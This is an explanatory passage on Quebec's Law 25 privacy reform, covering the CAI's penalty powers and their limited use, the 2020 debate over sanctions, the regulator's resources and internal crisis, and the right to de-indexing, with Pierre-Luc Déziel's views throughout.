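The CAI can itself impose an administrative monetary penalty of up to C$10 million or 2% of the business's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. To obtain a penal fine, it must prosecute within five years of the offence, and a judge decides the amount, up to C$25 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This maximum doubles for a repeat offence. Both powers took effect on 22 September 2023, as Brabander and Therrien explain in *Loi 25* (2024), a bulletin from the law firm Osler.

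For a firm with C$2 billion in turnover, the maximum administrative penalty is C$40 million (2%) and the maximum fine is C$80 million (4%), because both exceed the fixed amounts of C$10 million and C$25 million. For a firm with C$5 million in turnover, the percentages come to only C$100,000 and C$200,000, so the fixed amounts are the maximums. The percentage exceeds the fixed amount above C$500 million in turnover for administrative penalties (10 million divided by 0.02) and above C$625 million for fines (25 million divided by 0.04).

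The small firm therefore faces maximum penalties of two and five times its annual turnover, while the large one faces at most 2% or 4% for a first offence. Because the maximums are high enough to ruin a small business, its protection depends on how the CAI and the courts use their discretion.

A business can face either an administrative penalty or prosecution if it collects or uses personal information unlawfully, fails to report a confidentiality incident when it has to, or neglects security. Failing to tell someone about an automated decision can lead only to an administrative penalty, while trying to identify people from anonymized information, obstructing an investigation or disobeying a CAI order can lead only to prosecution. Under a framework it published in May 2023, the CAI generally prefers prosecution when the consequences are serious, the offender acted intentionally or carelessly,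 or earlier penalties did not lead to adequate corrections.

Before imposing an administrative penalty, the CAI sends the business a notice of non-compliance. The business can respond and must fix the problem without delay. If it doesn't, the CAI can impose the penalty, and the business can ask for a review and then go to the Court of Québec. A business can also give the CAI an undertaking to correct the breach, and the CAI can attach conditions, including a payment. If the business complies with the undertaking, the CAI can't penalize it for that breach.

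Law 25 also lets people sue for punitive damages of at least C$1,000 when a business injures them by violating their rights intentionally or through gross fault. If 10,000 customers each proved their case, the total would be at least C$10 million, which is the fixed maximum for an administrative penalty. Delwaide and Aylwin, the lawyers from Fasken, had warned the committee that this would expose businesses to class actions.

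### Support and objections in 2020

According to BLG, Déziel considered the CAI's new powers necessary and pertinent. He supported the regulator's freedom to adjust penalties to the size of the organization and the gravity of the offence. Because the maximums are fixed, this freedom matters most to small firms.

Business witnesses were less willing to rely on the CAI's judgement. The Fédération canadienne de l'entreprise indépendante said the penalties were very high for small firms and could threaten the survival of some that had tried to comply in good faith. It wanted warnings before any fine. The Fédération des chambres de commerce worried more about how many penalties a business might receive than about their size.

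Gratton argued that high penalties could discourage innovation and that international companies might avoid Quebec if it represented only a small part of their business. Gratton suggested basing penalties on local turnover and on the harm done. Suppose the firm with C$2 billion in turnover earns 3% of it, or C$60 million, in Quebec. A limit of 2% of local turnover would be C$1.2 million instead of C$40 million. The lower limit is more proportionate to the Quebec market, but a firm that expected to earn C$5 million by misusing data might accept the risk.

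Therrien, then the federal privacy commissioner, wanted sanctions proportional to what an organization gained by ignoring the rules. He said sanctions should ensure compliance, not punish, and should not prevent innovation. He nevertheless called the sanctions in the bill "excellent" and considered keeping them essential.

Delwaide and Aylwin had a different objection, about procedure. They wanted to limit administrative penalties to technical breaches and leave large sums to the courts, which offer stronger safeguards. They were also concerned that the CAI would designate an unidentified person from outside its divisions to impose the penalties. They pointed out that nobody had ever applied the penal provisions already in the Private Sector Act, so it was wrong to conclude that prosecution didn't work. But the lack of prosecutions could equally suggest that the CAI needed a sanction it could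 use without going to court.

The adopted law kept worldwide turnover as the basis for penalties. Its notice of non-compliance gives businesses something close to the warning several of them wanted.

### What the CAI has done with its powers

The Commission d'accès à l'information (2026) stated in a letter of 9 January that it had not yet imposed any administrative monetary penalties. Four months later, in written answers on its budget, the Commission d'accès à l'information (2026) reported no such penalties and no penal fines for the financial year 2025–26. More than two years after the new powers took effect, none of the large penalties that had worried business witnesses had been imposed.

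The CAI carried out ten administrative investigations that year, seven after complaints and three on its own initiative. Four people worked on investigations full time. The CAI received 863 complaints in the first eleven months, though it can also deal with a complaint through an inspection or by explaining the rules to the organization.

In May 2025, the CAI ordered Crane Supply, which had cameras in the cabs of its delivery trucks, to keep only a limited number of seconds of footage before and after an incident or stop filming in the cabs. The company also had to stop recording once the engine was off and destroy the excess footage, and it complied. The CAI also investigated TikTok jointly with the federal, Alberta and British Columbia regulators, and they published their final report in September 2025.

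The CAI has been strict about biometric data, such as fingerprints and facial measurements. According to Osler's *Les 10 grandes tendances en matière de protection de la vie privée*, the CAI's decisions on Transcontinental in 2024 and Métro in 2025 confirmed its scepticism about whether businesses need biometric systems and whether those systems are proportionate. Businesses that declare a biometric system often receive a non-binding letter pointing out possible violations.

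The absence of penalties therefore does not mean that the CAI has been inactive. A business that corrects a breach after a notice can avoid a penalty, and Crane Supply shows that an order can be enough. But penalties are also meant to influence businesses that the CAI never investigates, and these may not take the threat seriously if they have never heard of anyone paying one.

### The resources Déziel asked for

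In March 2021, the CAI asked the government for about C$12.4 million a year and 118 permanent staff to apply the reform. It was told to ask for less because of the economic situation, and reduced its request to about C$9.2 million a year and 79 staff. The March 2022 budget gave it C$19.5 million over five years, an average of C$3.9 million a year, and 41 posts.

In 2021–22, before the reform, the Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI) had a budget of C$8.3 million and an authorized staff equivalent to 73 full-time employees. According to its five-year report, the figures for 2026–27 are C$12.2 million, up 47% before adjusting for inflation, and 92 employees, up 26%. The CAI calls its resources insufficient in the report. Between 2021–22 and 2025–26, complaints increased by 414% and notices of confidentiality incidents by 478%, partly because Law 25 made it compulsory to report serious incidents.

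The CAI also received 1,180 research agreements or copies of agreements in 2025–26, nearly all under the health information law. The CAI notes in its five-year report that the government gave it no new money or staff for its duties under that law. Déziel's proposal that the CAI regularly audit researchers would have added considerably to this work.

These figures come from an organization that is asking for more money, but the gap between what it requested and what it received is documented. Déziel's condition was only partly met. Extra money alone would have achieved little, because the CAI also needed permission to hire. It ended 2025–26 with an estimated surplus of C$633,653, which it attributed to a cut in the number of staff it was allowed to employ.

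The cabinet's treasury board sets the CAI's budget and staff limit, although the CAI supervises the government's handling of personal information. The CAI wants to transfer these decisions to the Bureau de l'Assemblée nationale, the legislature's administrative board. It also wants to limit administrative penalties to breaches that it can establish objectively, and to add some objective breaches that the law does not currently cover. Delwaide and Aylwin proposed a similar limit, to technical breaches, in 2020.

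The CAI also has serious internal problems. In late 2026, an outside firm assessed its working climate at the request of Quebec's workplace standards board, and 81 people, 88% of the staff, took part. According to Droit-inc's *Une firme externe confirme l’ampleur de la crise à la Commission d’accès* (2026), 91% of them had seen unconstructive behaviour from senior management and 54% were thinking of leaving because of the climate. For about a year, nobody had been responsible for answering the telephone, and employees took turns following up on voicemail. A bigger budget would not restore trust between the staff and senior management, though it might ease the workload.

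### Removing search results

Law 25 also created a right to de-indexing. Under section 28.1 of the Private Sector Act, in force since 22 September 2023, people can require a business to stop disseminating their personal information or to de-index a link attached to their name that leads to it. They are entitled to this if the dissemination breaks the law or a court order. If it doesn't, they must meet three conditions:

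1. the dissemination seriously injures their reputation or privacy;
2. the injury is clearly greater than the public's interest in knowing the information or anyone's interest in free expression; and
3. the request goes no further than necessary to stop the injury from continuing.

The assessment must take into account whether the person is a public figure, whether the information concerns them as a minor, and whether it is accurate and up to date. Other factors include the information's sensitivity, its context, the time that has passed and, if the information concerns a criminal case, any pardon.

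Suppose a woman was convicted of shoplifting at 19 and later pardoned. Fifteen years on, a newspaper article about the case is still the top result for her name. The pardon and the passage of time support de-indexing the article, although its accuracy weighs against that. De-indexing would restrict expression less than deletion, because the article would stay online and people could still find it by searching for the shop's name. If she ran for mayor, the public would have a stronger interest in finding the article.

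According to BLG, Déziel did not oppose such a right and endorsed a draft position paper by the federal privacy commissioner. He was not worried about free speech, because he thought judges could strike the right balance. The Ligue des droits et libertés supported some form of the right for children but took no final position on adults. It objected to letting private companies decide what to remove, because it thought they would follow their own interests. It wanted a separate and more thorough debate.

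The adopted law gives children no automatic right, but it makes a person's age at the time a factor. It also leaves the first decision to the company, as the Ligue feared. The woman in the example must first apply to the search engine. If it refuses, she can take the dispute to the CAI and, in some cases, appeal to the Court of Québec.

Déziel's confidence in judges is reasonable for disputes that reach them, but many may not. In the eleven months to February 2026, the CAI took an average of 433 days to decide a case without a postponement and 670 days with one. These averages cover all its disputes, not just those about search results. If the search engine agrees too readily to remove a result, its decision may also go unchallenged, because the woman has no reason to complain and the newspaper may never find out that its article has disappeared from the results for her name.

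The CAI wants to abolish the appeal to the Court of Québec so that challenges to its decisions go straight to judicial review in the Superior Court, where judges usually ask whether a decision was reasonable instead of deciding the case again. The CAI argues that the extra appeal makes it harder for citizens to get a final answer. It is now up to the government and the Assembly to act on this and the report's 73 other recommendations, as Vernier notes in *La CAI veut supprimer l’appel à la Cour du Québec* (2026).

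### His verdict in 2023

Déziel spoke more broadly and favourably about Law 25 in his interview with ULaval nouvelles in early 2023. He said it gave Quebec's privacy rules a "second souffle", or new lease of life, and took account of new realities such as profiling and biometric data. He described the GDPR, which inspired it, as solid and muscular, and noted that countries in Asia and Africa were adopting similar laws. The interview promoted a round table for the CAI's fortieth anniversary, where he was to appear with its president, so it was not an obvious occasion for detailed criticism.

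The law supports Déziel's point about new technologies. A business that uses technology to identify, locate or profile people must tell them so and explain how they can activate those functions. Anyone setting up a database of biometric characteristics must declare it to the CAI at least 60 days before using it.

Asked what remained to be done, Déziel gave the example of police using facial recognition to identify someone in a crowd. He said police generally need a specific warrant to search a home or tap a telephone, but no specific warrant exists for facial recognition, although it is intrusive. Law 25's rules for businesses could not provide for one, because the Private Sector Act does not govern police forces, which come under the separate statute for public bodies. Warrants for criminal investigations are also mainly a matter of federal law.

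Déziel distinguished facial recognition from software that reads facial features anonymously, but said that the anonymous software also raised concerns. He mentioned the controversy over a pilot project to analyse shoppers' behaviour by video at Place Ste-Foy, a shopping centre in Quebec City. These concerns complicate the position he took in 2020, because a test based on the probability of identification might not cover such a system.

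Déziel thought the greatest danger was that people would conclude it was too late or too difficult to protect privacy. He argued that the more organizations know about people, the more power they have over them. A company that knows what someone eats, reads and listens to can influence or even manipulate that person's behaviour. He said people should not give up, because democracy depends on a fair distribution of power. The CAI took up a similar theme in its 2026 report. It said individual control has limits and proposed studying collective control of data and special duties for dominant organizations.

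Déziel does not appear to have published a general assessment of Law 25 since then. His recent work concerns health data. Déziel (2026), a set of slides dated 26 January, covers researchers' access to such data and data governance centred on accountability. It also lists a day of discussion on 13 March 2026 about how effective the health information law is in practice.
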